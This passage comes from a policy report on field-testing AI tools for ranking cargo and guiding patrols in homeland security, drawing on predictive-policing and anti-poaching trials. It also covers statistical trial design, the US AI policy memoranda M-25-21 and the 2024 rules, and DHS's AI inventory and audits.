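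A standard formula shows how much this matters:

effective number of segments = total segments / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the average number of segments in a day, about 2.6, and r is the correlation between segments on the same day. If r is 0, the trial has 54 independent observations. If r is 0.5, it has about 30, and if r is 1, it has only 21, one for each day. The published significance tests assume 54. The difference in captures is large and might well still be significant under a stricter test, but the unit of analysis should have been the day, or the week if the schedules changed weekly.

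#### Officers' own changes

Officers could also ask for a new schedule if they thought another place would be more productive. They did this on 8 of the 10 random days and never on a game-theoretic day. Delle Fave and colleagues concluded that officers' knowledge had improved the random schedules and that the game-theoretic schedules had still outperformed them. That may be right, but officers check few tickets while they are moving to a better spot, so the changes could also have lowered the random schedules' results. The pattern also suggests that officers could recognise a poor schedule without a label, which weakens the blinding.

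#### Too short for passengers to adapt

The trial included 27 hours of patrols spread over a month, too little for any passenger to have learned much from them. It therefore could not properly test the main argument for game theory, which is that people who study the patrols cannot exploit them. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a trial of about a year, though they say security agencies usually avoid long experiments because they disrupt daily work. A short trial of a tool that ranks cargo may instead overstate the tool's value, by ending before smugglers adapt.

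### When staff depart from the advice

As in an exercise, the agency should log each time a supervisor overrides the tool, and why. It should still count every week in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if staff ignored the tool that week. This rule is called intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving those weeks out can produce a false result, even though it looks fairer.

Suppose the tool has no effect, and the trial has 48 weeks with it and 48 without. In eight weeks of each group, an informant gives the agency a good tip and inspectors find six threats a week. In the other 40, they find three a week. Both groups average 3.5. Now suppose supervisors set the tool's list aside whenever they have a tip, and testers drop those eight weeks because "the tool wasn't used". The average for the weeks with the tool falls to three, so inspectors appear to find one fewer threat every two weeks because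 of a tool that has no effect.

If the tool makes no difference, evaluators can use the log of overrides to help determine whether the tool's advice was poor or whether nobody followed it.

### Limiting spillover

Officers may learn from the tool and apply the lesson in weeks when they do not have it. If it keeps flagging a certain kind of importer, they will start looking for those importers themselves. This is good for security but shrinks the tool's measured gain. The agency can check whether the officers' own lists become more like the tool's between the early and late weeks of the trial.

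Work can also carry over from one week to the next. If inspectors open a container on Monday because it was on last week's list, the find should be credited to last week's list. Mohler and colleagues suggest separating the two conditions with buffer days, whose results testers discard, or randomly assigning whole weeks instead of days. Both make a trial longer. In their own trial, they relied partly on earlier evidence that a police patrol's effect on crime lasts about two hours.

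If smugglers can easily switch between certain ports, the agency should enter those ports in the lottery as one group. It should also watch for changes at ports outside the trial. At comparison ports, it should block access to the tool, as Philadelphia's police did in a trial of crime-forecasting software by blocking the comparison districts' logins.

### How many weeks are enough

When events occur independently, the number in a week follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The number of weeks needed in each group is then roughly

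n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

where a and b are the average weekly finds with and without the tool. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The sum a + b measures the noise, and a − b is the effect the agency hopes to see.

If the tool raises weekly finds from 2.5 to 3.5, n is 7.84 × 6 / 1, or about 48 weeks in each group. The trial would take 96 weeks, nearly two years.

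| Finds a week with the tool | Finds a week without it | Weeks in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 48 |
| 4 | 3 | 55 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 204 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the length of the trial, so an agency can quickly confirm that a very good tool works but could wait eight years to confirm that a modest one does. Spillover also lengthens the trial, because it shrinks the measured effect. If officers keep half of the tool's benefit during the weeks they work without it, the 48-week trial would have to run for about 200 weeks.

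Counting more threats would shorten the trial. They could come from other agencies that join or from dummy weapons hidden at the same rate in both groups. Testing the lists against each other within each week also helps. In the replay example, that would take about nine weeks, compared with 16 if whole weeks were assigned to one list or the other. Splitting the agency's work among eight ports and counting "port-weeks" doesn't help. It gives eight times as many units, but each port finds only an eighth as many threats, so the formula still gives a trial of about two years.

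The agency would do better to plan the trial around the gain it hopes for and set the pass mark somewhat lower. Suppose it will buy the tool only if the tool finds at least one more threat a week in the trial. If the true gain is exactly one, the measured gain will fall below one by chance about half the time, and the agency will reject a tool that does what it asked for. With 48 weeks in each group, a measured gain of one is consistent with a true gain between 0.3 and 1.7.

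#### Counts that vary more than expected

Real counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, which is called overdispersion. For example, one smuggling ring may send five containers in a week and then none for two months.

Police data from Shreveport, Louisiana, show how large the effect can be. Before a trial there, RAND found that one group of police districts averaged 46 property crimes a month each, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A Poisson distribution with that mean would have a standard deviation of 6.8. The variance was about twice the mean in this group and nearly three times in the other (mean 51, standard deviation 12). Some of that variation was seasonal, and blocks would remove part of it.

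The required number of weeks rises in proportion to the variance. If the variance of the cargo agency's weekly finds is twice the mean, the agency needs about 95 weeks in each group instead of 48. It can estimate the variance from its baseline log before committing to a trial.

#### When nothing happens

Some outcomes, such as an outage that leaves the supervisor with no list at all, are so rare that a trial may record none even though the risk is real. If the chance of an event in each of n observations is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. A tool that runs for 48 weeks without an outage could still have a weekly outage risk of 3/48, or about 6%, which would mean about three outages a year.

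### When to stop

The agency should fix the length of the trial in advance. If testers check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they look significant, they will often stop on a result that is due to chance. With ten evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, a useless tool has about a 19% chance of appearing to make a difference at some point. If the agency wants the option to stop early, it can plan one or two interim checks and require much stronger evidence at each.

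Someone outside the project should review signs of harm, such as delays, complaints and missed threats, as they come in, and should have the authority to stop the trial if these exceed a limit set beforehand.

Extending a trial because the result is disappointing causes the same problem as stopping it because the result is good. Shreveport's police planned to run their trial from June to November 2012 and continued into December because they had money left, not because of the results. By then many of the staff involved were on leave, and the police learned little from the extra month.

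### What happened when police tried it

Police forces tested crime-forecasting software in the 2010s, and their trials are useful as history, though the programs were far simpler than current AI. Early results looked good. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, Atlanta's police tried PredPol (later renamed Geolitica) in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones while it rose in the others, and the department expanded the program citywide. The institute found that stricter tests gave more modest results.

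Three of those tests used random assignment. Shreveport's police assigned districts to use either monthly forecasts or ordinary maps of recent crimes, and RAND evaluated the results. Los Angeles used the daily draw described above. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared normal policing with three ways of responding to forecasts.

| | Shreveport, 2012 | Los Angeles, 2011–13 | Philadelphia, 2015–16 |
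|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned by lot | 6 districts | 510 days across three divisions | 20 districts |
| Comparison | Patrols guided by maps of recent crimes | Patrols guided by analysts' maps | Normal policing without the software |
| Did officers follow the plan? | In part, and their hours fell by more than 60% | They spent similar time in both kinds of box | In part, for some of each shift |
| Main result | No significant effect on property crime | 7.4% less crime in a statistical model, but similar totals on both kinds of day | 31% less property crime with marked cars, not significant |

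#### Too little to count

Shreveport's trial was almost certain to be inconclusive. The police chose by lottery two of four high-crime districts and one of two others to use the forecasts, so only 12 selections were possible. Even if the districts with forecasts had improved by the largest possible margin, there was a one in 12 (8%) chance of a draw that favoured them this much. A test based on the lottery alone could therefore never have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. RAND calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the change.

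The Philadelphia trial had more districts but fewer crimes. For each eight-hour shift, the software picked three 500-foot squares in each district, and the researchers added the surrounding squares. Over three months, only 68 property crimes took place in these areas during the trial's shifts across the five comparison districts. A 31% cut would have prevented about 21 crimes. The effect was also very uncertain, with a 95% range from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more.

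The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions assessment, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, concluded that the experiment did not have its intended effects. Ratcliffe and colleagues were more hopeful about marked cars but warned that the number of crimes prevented would be small. The trial could not distinguish a very useful patrol from a useless one, so its results are consistent with both conclusions.

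#### Plans that faded

In Shreveport, commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers should do in the forecast areas, but the meetings never took place. One command targeted people with serious criminal records and the other focused on drugs. Officers worked 1,144 hours on the project in August and 410 in September, because illness, holidays and other overtime work took staff away.

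Property crime in two of the three districts fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts in the first four months, when officers were putting in the most hours. But RAND picked those districts and months after the trial and treated the result as exploratory. The drop might mean that the forecasts work when officers have enough time, that extra patrols work with or without forecasts, or that crime fell by chance.

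In Philadelphia, observers rode along on 101 shifts to see what the officers did. During the property-crime phase, at least half of the observed cars were in the target areas for only about 3.5 hours of the eight-hour shift. Officers also made arrests, answered other calls and took breaks. Ratcliffe and colleagues sensibly counted crimes from the whole shift, because a police department that adopted the software would face the same interruptions.

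#### Testing the tool or the extra patrol

The Philadelphia result for marked cars also doesn't separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of the patrols. Those districts received forecasts and a car dedicated to the forecast areas, while the comparison districts had neither. A car sent to last year's worst blocks might have done equally well. Officers in another group of districts got the forecasts at roll call without a dedicated car, and property crime there was no lower than in the comparison districts. For the same reason, the cargo agency should not assign more inspectors to the weeks with the tool.

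A tool also has to send people to places they would not otherwise go. Shreveport's forecasts changed little from month to month, and RAND's observers heard officers say they already knew where the hot spots were. NIJ's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, a summary by the federal research institute that paid for the trial, recommends checking how far forecast maps and ordinary maps differ in where they send officers. Comparing a tool's list of shipments with the existing list takes an afternoon, and if the two share 190 of 200 shipments, a two-year trial has little point.

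In Los Angeles the maps did differ. In one division, the program's and the analyst's boxes overlapped by only 9%. But 97% of the program's boxes on one day reappeared the next, so the program mostly sent officers to the same places. A fixed list of the year's worst blocks would have been a useful third option in the lottery.

#### Where the 7.4% came from

Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols guided by the program cut crime by 7.4%, while patrols guided by analysts had no significant effect. Recorded crime was about the same on the program's days as on the analysts' days, so the 7.4% is not the difference between them. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 crimes on the program's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62. Across all three divisions, the published totals, which leave out some shifts, work out at about 7.8 crimes a day per division on the program's days and 7.7 on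 the analysts'.

The 7.4% comes from a regression, a statistical model that related each day's crime to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. Each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes on the program's days and 0.47 fewer on the analysts' days. The lottery determined which map officers received, not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time to spare, and they have less spare time on days with a lot of crime. More patrol time could therefore be associated with less crime even if the patrols prevented none.

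The evidence that the two maps differ is also weak. Only one of the two estimates was statistically significant, but the gap between them is 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.67, so chance could easily have produced it.

None of this proves that the program failed. If both estimates were correct, the program would have prevented about one more crime every three days than the analysts did. By the formula above, a trial would need roughly 1,000 days in each group to detect a difference that small, and this one had about 250. The better evidence for the program comes from its silent tests, in which it predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol and three others held stock in it, so an independent repeat would have been especially valuable.

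### Rangers and poachers

Wildlife rangers have a problem much like the cargo agency's. They can patrol only a small part of a park, and their records show poaching only where they have been. Researchers have tested poaching forecasts for rangers in Uganda and Cambodia, again with older models.

*WILDLIFE CRIMEFIGHTING BREAKTHROUGH* (2016), a Wildlife Conservation Society announcement, reported a field test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area. By using past patrol data to decide where to go, rangers increased their detections of illegal activity by as much as 250% without more staff. That figure is the best result, not the typical one. But the number of rangers is fixed, like the number of cargo inspectors, so a rise in detections is closer to what the cargo agency needs than the Metro officers' increase in ticket checks.

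Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2018) ran two rounds of tests in the same area of whether a model could predict the level of poaching. In the larger round, rangers walked about 450 kilometres over five months in 27 areas. A later test in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary sent rangers to places that a model had rated high, medium or low for poaching. The rangers put similar effort into each group of places and found no poaching in the low-rated ones.

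The visits to low-rated places are the most useful feature of that design. They serve the same purpose as random inspections of low-ranked cargo, and the 3/n rule still applies. If rangers searched 30 low-rated places and found nothing, poachers could still be active in up to about 10% of all low-rated places.

These tests measured whether rangers found more snares or other signs of poaching, not whether fewer animals died. By one estimate, rangers remove only about 10% of snares, so patrols have to work mainly by deterring poachers. Patrol records from two Ugandan parks suggest that patrols deter some poaching but also that poachers move to nearby areas. A trial that compared neighbouring areas could therefore count a poacher who moved as a success in one area and a failure in the other.

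### Is it wrong to withhold the tool?

Some managers will object that if the tool might catch a weapon, it is unethical to switch it off for half the weeks. This objection is strong when there is already good evidence that the tool works. In the example with 48 weeks in each group, if the tool finds one more threat a week, staff will miss 48 threats that they would have caught with it.

Before the trial, nobody knows whether the tool will find more threats. It might equally find one fewer a week than officers do without it, because its advice replaces some of their good choices. An agency that adopted it everywhere without a trial would miss 52 more threats a year, and without a comparison group it might never notice. Wrong advice also harms the people whose cargo it delays, and they have as strong a claim to a proper test as anyone.

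The comparison group is protected too. Mohler and colleagues used the department's existing methods as the comparison, having ruled out a comparison with no policing on practical and ethical grounds. In the cargo trial, officers would still choose 200 shipments in the weeks without the tool, as they always have.

An agency can reduce the risk of withholding the tool in several ways. If specific intelligence points to a shipment, inspectors should open it regardless of the lottery result and record the reason in the log. If the agency cannot install the tool at every port at once, it can draw lots for the order, which provides a comparison without making any port wait longer than necessary.

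A field trial should also leave out any option that has already failed. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department refused to include fixed schedules in the fare trial because a missed train could make the rest of the day's plan useless. Interruptions had disrupted four of five earlier trials of such schedules. The same reasoning can rule out a trial. If the cargo agency's silent running and dummy weapons had shown that the tool found twice as many threats as the officers, with no more delay to lawful cargo, it would be hard to defend a two-year trial that left the tool unused in half the weeks. Eight weeks with the tool and eight without it would be enough to check a gain that large.

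## What United States rules require and what agencies disclose

Federal AI policy requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it. It does not require a field trial, and an agency can meet the requirement with much weaker evidence than a trial would give. If an agency decides that its tool is not high-impact, these rules do not require it to test the tool.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the government-wide rules on AI. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the current ones in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). They apply to DHS, but not to AI in national security systems, such as those for intelligence or military command. The safeguards for high-impact AI do not apply to intelligence agencies, including DHS's intelligence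 office.

### Which tools count as high-impact

Under M-25-21, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action that has a legal, binding, material or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. These include effects on privacy, access to government services, critical infrastructure and public safety.

The memorandum also lists purposes that count as high-impact unless an agency official decides otherwise and notifies the agency's chief AI officer in writing. Several are everyday homeland security work, such as forecasting crime, detecting weapons, enforcing controls on shipping, and assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country. The list would probably cover the invented cargo agency's ranking tool.

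The requirements don't cover software that only follows rules written by people. The weighted rules CBP was using for maritime cargo in 2012 would probably be exempt, while a machine-learning model that gave officers the same kind of score would not. An agency that replaces weighted rules with such a model may have to test the new tool without ever having tested the old one, which is another reason to measure the baseline first.

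### Seven safeguards and a deadline

| Safeguard | What M-25-21 requires | At the cargo agency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests and risk plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Check the ranking before officers see it |
| Impact assessment | Expected benefit, data quality, costs, effects on rights, independent review and a signature accepting the risk | Compare expected finds with the officers' three a week |
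| Monitoring | Continued testing and periodic human review | Look for changes in flags and finds after each update |
| Training | Regular training specific to the tool | Teach supervisors what a score does and doesn't mean |
| Human oversight | Suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Let the supervisor replace any shipment, and keep the old method ready |
| Appeals | Timely human review for people affected, where appropriate | Let an importer contest repeated inspections |
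| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Collect complaints from officers and shippers |

The impact assessment comes closest to requiring a baseline, because it must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. But the agency can support the comparison with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a few paragraphs of argument might be enough. The independent reviewer, who must work for the agency and must not have helped develop the tool, comments on the assessment but does not have to repeat any tests.

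If a vendor won't share its code or data, the agency can query the tool and observe the output, or send the vendor test cases and get the results back. An agency that sends out test cases should keep the answers to itself and use new cases next time, since the vendor could train its next version on the old ones. Vought encourages agencies to check that vendors are not training on test cases.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the safeguards in place. They had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply.

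#### Pilots and waivers

Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. A field trial could qualify, though M-25-21 sets no maximum length or size. An eight-week trial at one port would be much easier to defend as a pilot than a two-year trial at every port. The cargo agency couldn't let shippers opt out, because smugglers would do so.

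The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular tool if a written risk assessment finds that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it, as far as law and policy allow. The same publication rule applies when an agency decides that a listed use is not high-impact.

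### Real-world testing in the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum by the previous OMB director, Shalanda Young. The earlier memorandum required agencies to test AI that affected safety or rights "in a real-world context," under conditions that matched actual use as closely as possible. Agencies were not supposed to use a tool if the results did not show that it would deliver its expected benefits.

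| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | As close as possible to actual use | Tests must "reflect expected real-world outcomes" |
| Proof of benefit | Test results should demonstrate it | The agency must identify expected benefits |
| Repeat testing | At least yearly, in a real-world context | Periodic, where feasible |
| Differences between demographic groups | Agencies must test for them if the tool affects rights | No explicit test |
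| Staff training | Must address automation bias | Must cover how to interpret output and manage risks |
| Who can decide that a listed use is exempt | The chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", in writing |

The new wording on test conditions leaves more room for interpretation. The cargo agency could argue that a replay of last year's notices reflects expected real-world outcomes, even though a replay misses faults that appear only in live work. M-25-21 still mentions testing in real-world conditions, but it only encourages this, where practicable, for AI that agencies buy.

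Agencies still have to stop using high-impact AI if they can't adequately reduce its risks, but they are no longer expected to show a benefit before using it. This is a serious loss when the tool ranks cargo, because the most likely failure is that it adds nothing to what officers already find.

The 2024 rules were less strict in practice than this comparison may suggest. Much of the passage on testing used "should", not "must", and agencies could ask for an extra year to comply. The safeguards became compulsory on 1 December 2024, four months before OMB replaced them, so there was little time to see whether they improved testing.

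### Homeland Security's own directive

DHS first issued its own AI policy, Directive 139-08, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, according to FedScoop. A revised version took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reported that most of it matches the 2025 text, including a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. But a new provision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the list of prohibited uses.

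Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that a rule that provides for its own waiver is not a rule. He objected that waivers never expire and need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and no notice to Congress or the public. A waiver does have to be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thought a chief AI officer could easily write a justification that met this condition.

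The condition should give the testing requirement some protection. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the chief AI officer can't use the directive alone to exempt a high-impact tool from testing before use. An exemption would require a waiver under M-25-21, which involves a risk assessment, yearly renewal and a report to OMB. The directive's own prohibitions have less protection because M-25-21 contains no list of banned uses. Where no statute or other policy forbids the same conduct, the condition may restrict very little.

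The revised directive also directs DHS to share its AI models and code across the department and the rest of government. Bowman warned that one office could pick up a model that another had reviewed for a different mission. Test results from the first mission may not apply to the second either. A model that ranks sea cargo well may do badly with air parcels, where the declarations, the goods and the time available all differ. Under M-25-21, a major change of purpose counts as a "significant modification", and the agency has to reassess the tool. The office that borrows a model should therefore run its own tests.

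### What the inventory shows about testing

Federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* counted 67 uses in DHS's 2023 inventory and 158 active ones in the next. By January 2026 there were 205, according to figures in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS listed 51 of these as high-impact and 108 as not. The other 46 had purposes on OMB's list, but DHS decided they did not meet the definition of high-impact.

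In January, some of the high-impact tools were in use without all the safeguards. ICE began using a language model to score job applicants' résumés that month, before finishing pre-deployment testing. Mobile Fortify, an app that helps agents identify people from their faces or fingerprints, had been in use since May 2025, but ICE had not yet finished the app's impact assessment or set up monitoring, a fail-safe or an appeals process.

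#### The audit in February

In February, GAO found that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). GAO had told DHS in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) to fill the gaps in its inventory, and it still found gaps when it checked again in 2024.

However, the finding addressed whether the inventory was complete, not whether the tools worked. For example, several safeguard entries for a licence-plate tool read "in-progress". Such an entry can satisfy an auditor checking for missing information, even though the agency hasn't finished the test.

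#### The update in July

DHS posted an updated inventory in July, three months after OMB's deadline. FedScoop reported that DHS had filled in most of the safeguard sections for high-impact tools. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what had happened between April and July with the tools whose safeguards were missing from the earlier version.

Some entries had become less informative. CBP reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had supplied. ICE moved the licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although DHS said it had been operational since September 2025, and also removed the tool's safeguard entries. Both changes may be justified, but readers can't tell from the inventory whether they are.

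The entry for Mobile Fortify shows that a completed form can reveal little about performance. Its answer on whether ICE monitors the app for harm to privacy and civil rights is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes noted that the entry gives no results from this monitoring and no accuracy rate. The entry also states that ICE does not test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. Even if CBP tests them well on its own photographs, ICE would need to know how they perform on pictures its agents take in the street.

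#### What outside analysts want to know

In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued that DHS and ICE had not met even the current administration's minimal standards. They also found that the inventory gave too little detail for the public to judge the risks and effects of particular systems. Bowman wanted a written reason for every decision to downgrade a tool. M-25-21 already requires agencies to publish those reasons where they lawfully can.

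The DHS inspector general found that the department had initially left 66 AI uses off its public list, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

To judge whether a tool improves decisions, a reader needs to know which version the agency tested, on how many cases, against what baseline, and with how many misses and false alarms. ICE retired its Hurricane Score, which rated how likely people were to abscond, after seven years of use. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that her "guess" was that it had not helped in the way ICE intended. After that much use, outside experts should have enough information to judge whether a tool helped.

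### Does human review keep a tool out of the high-impact class?

DHS decided that 46 of its AI uses were not high-impact. For most of them, it reasoned that the AI supports a decision without being the principal basis for it. ELITE, for example, extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records, and officers check the leads before deciding what to do. DHS similarly wrote that the AI in its surveillance towers, which detect people near the border and alert agents, "merely alerts to the presence of an item".

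In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), Emily Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, called this reasoning a fallacy, arguing that people can't review an AI output without being influenced by it. Agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the towers' alerts determine where they go. Froude overstated how widely DHS uses the argument, because the department classes Mobile Fortify as high-impact, but the objection to the tower decision is strong.

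M-25-21 partly supports both sides. A footnote allows for AI that plays a part in high-impact work without being a principal basis for the decision, so DHS can reasonably consider how much a tool contributes. But a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The definition also refers to "a" principal basis, not "the", so an officer's judgement and a tool's score could both be principal bases for a decision. Human review alone therefore can't determine whether a use is high-impact.

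Froude's argument is also too broad if any influence on a person is enough to make a tool high-impact, because nearly every search engine or map would then qualify. The experiments on how people use advice show that influence varies greatly with the task and the person, so an agency should measure it.

The cargo agency could do this with records from its silent run and its trial. Officers choose 40 of the 200 shipments on the tool's list without seeing it. Suppose the supervisor keeps 180 of them once she sees the list. The tool has then changed about 140 of the week's 200 inspections, and the agency would find it hard to deny that the tool's output is a principal basis for them. If she kept only 50, the tool would have changed about 10, and the agency would have a much stronger argument that the output is not a principal basis, but a much weaker one for buying the tool.

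Human review also covers only what the tool shows people. An agent can look at a tower's image and see that the "person" is a cow, but can't review someone the tower never flagged. The cargo supervisor may examine all 200 shipments on the list and none of the other 9,800, and the low ranking may be the main reason nobody opens those. M-25-21's description of AI risk includes software that "silently declines to take an action", which fits this case. An agency that relies on human review to keep a tool out of the high-impact class should show that staff regularly check a sample of what the tool leaves out.

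### Publishing results without helping smugglers

In its checklist, NAIAC advises police departments to publish their test plans and results. Publishing them also lets outsiders find mistakes. But smugglers could use a full report on a cargo tool to learn how to avoid inspection.

The danger of publishing test results depends on how detailed they are. Suppose testers hide 100 dummy weapons, and inspectors find 38 of the 80 in machinery and two of the 20 in frozen food. If the agency publishes only the total, smugglers learn that about 60% of weapons get through. With the breakdown, they also learn to use frozen food, where 90% get through. The agency therefore has good reason to keep the breakdown secret. It may also have reason to withhold the total if it thinks a low detection rate would encourage more attempts.

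The agency could still publish the difference the tool made. "With the tool, inspectors found 10 more dummies per 100, with a margin of error from 3 fewer to 23 more" would show that the evidence is weak without disclosing how many weapons get through. A smuggler would also gain little from knowing how many weeks the trial lasted, how the agency assigned them, how much lawful cargo was delayed and whether the tool met its pass mark. The agency should decide what it will publish before it sees the results. If it releases figures only when they are good, smugglers can infer that unpublished results were bad.

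Other parts of government already disclose information selectively. The Department of Justice withheld some sensitive law enforcement details from the AI inventory it updated in January 2025. It applied the Freedom of Information Act standard and favored releasing part of an entry over withholding all of it. In its 2019 audit of airport security, GAO disclosed a problem with the covert tests without publishing any detection rates.

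#### Evaluators with access

Auditors can also examine AI uses that agencies don't disclose publicly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service, counted 126 active AI uses. The public inventory omitted 65 of these, about half, because they were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research and development.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared DHS's management of one AI tool with 11 recommended practices. The tool detects personal information in reports of cyber threats so that staff don't share it unnecessarily. DHS fully followed four of the practices and partly followed five. It had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether they were reliable. By January 2025 it had carried out all eight of GAO's recommendations, which included documenting its test methods. It had also begun tracking false detections.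 The audit did not assess the tool's accuracy, but it led DHS to keep better records, which later testers can use.

The cargo agency could also bring in independent evaluators with security clearances, perhaps from a national laboratory or a university. They would agree on the test plan with the agency, run the lottery and receive the logs directly, before managers could select from them. They would then write a restricted report with the full results and a public one with the design, the main finding and the reasons for confidence or doubt. The agency could remove details that would help smugglers, but it could not change the finding. The inspector general could settle disputes over what to remove.

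This arrangement requires the public to trust people whose evidence it can't see, and evaluators who depend on the agency for access and future contracts may hesitate to criticise it. A fixed contract that guarantees publication would help, as would having another body, such as OMB or Congress, choose the evaluators.

The agency can also prove that it did not rewrite a secret plan after the trial. Before the trial starts, it runs the plan through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a document into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work out the plan from the string, as long as the agency adds some random text to prevent guessing. An auditor who later receives the plan repeats the calculation, and if anyone has changed even one word, the strings will not match. This takes almost no effort, but it can't show that the plan was good.

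## Deciding how far to rely on the tool

An agency with good test results still has to decide how closely staff should follow the tool. The cargo agency could let its supervisor look up a score when she is unsure about a shipment, or it could use the tool's ranking to post inspectors to ports for a whole year. A bad ranking would do far more damage in the second case, so the agency should require stronger evidence before using the tool that way.

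### Four levels of reliance

The scale below is a proposal, not an official standard. At each level, the agency should also have the evidence listed for the levels before it.

| Level | At the cargo agency | Evidence to have first |
|---|---|---|
| Background information | Officers choose 200 shipments as before and can look up the tool's output | A replay and a silent run show that the output arrives on time and gets checkable facts right |
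| Second opinion | Officers draw up their own list, compare it with the tool's, and may change it | Random inspections find threats among shipments that only the tool picked, and an exercise shows that officers' changes improve the list |
| Default ranking | The supervisor starts from the tool's list and may replace any shipment | A field trial shows a gain over the baseline, and dummy weapons show which threats the tool misses |
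| Fixed allocation | The ranking sets budgets or postings, and staff can't change it case by case | Trials at several sites agree, the agency has checked whether smugglers move elsewhere, and independent evaluators have seen the full results |

Even with a fixed allocation, the software is still formally a decision-support tool because a manager approves the budget, but that one approval determines hundreds of later inspections.

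Reliance can also grow without anyone deciding it should. If officers are short of time on Mondays and stop drawing up their own list, the tool's second opinion has become a default ranking. If the supervisor keeps 198 of the tool's 200 shipments every week, the default ranking is close to a fixed allocation. The agency should therefore use the logs, rather than the written procedure, to judge how far it relies on the tool.

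#### What raises or lowers the bar

The right amount of evidence also depends on how much harm a bad tool would do before the agency got rid of it:

total loss = loss per week × (weeks to notice + weeks to undo)

Suppose a tool causes inspectors to miss one extra threat a week. If managers notice after four weeks and take another week to restore the old method, the agency misses five extra threats. If they take two years to notice and six months to move inspectors back, it misses 130. The same fault causes 26 times as many misses in the second case because feedback is slower and the decision is harder to reverse.

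The weekly loss includes harm to people whom the tool wrongly flags. A wrongly flagged traveller could be detained for a day, which is much worse than a day's delay to a container of tiles. For decisions about someone's liberty, an agency could reasonably demand a field trial even if the tool only gives a second opinion.

#### How published frameworks differ

The federal rules in M-25-21 require the same safeguards for a high-impact tool whether staff consult it occasionally or follow it every day.

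The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a closer match in 2014, a framework that sorts medical software into four categories by how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software informs a decision, drives it, or diagnoses or treats the patient. The framework has no separate factor for how quickly people discover mistakes, and that speed matters a great deal when the agency may never learn about a missed weapon.

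A much older scale, by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone and ignoring the person. It describes who has control but does not specify what evidence justifies each level.

### Plans whose results take years

A cargo list produces 200 inspection results a week, but a plan for flood defences may produce no comparable result for decades. A project that protects a town against a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has only about a 10% chance of facing such a flood in its first 10 years. A field trial of the kind described earlier is rarely possible, so planners need evidence other than outcomes.

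Planners can check the intermediate results a plan depends on. The Iowa model, for instance, used a letter grade to estimate savings from giving 15 communities technical advice about floods. Planners could predict how many of the 15 will change their building rules within two years. If they expected 12 and only three do, the savings estimate is probably too high, and they will know that long before the next flood.

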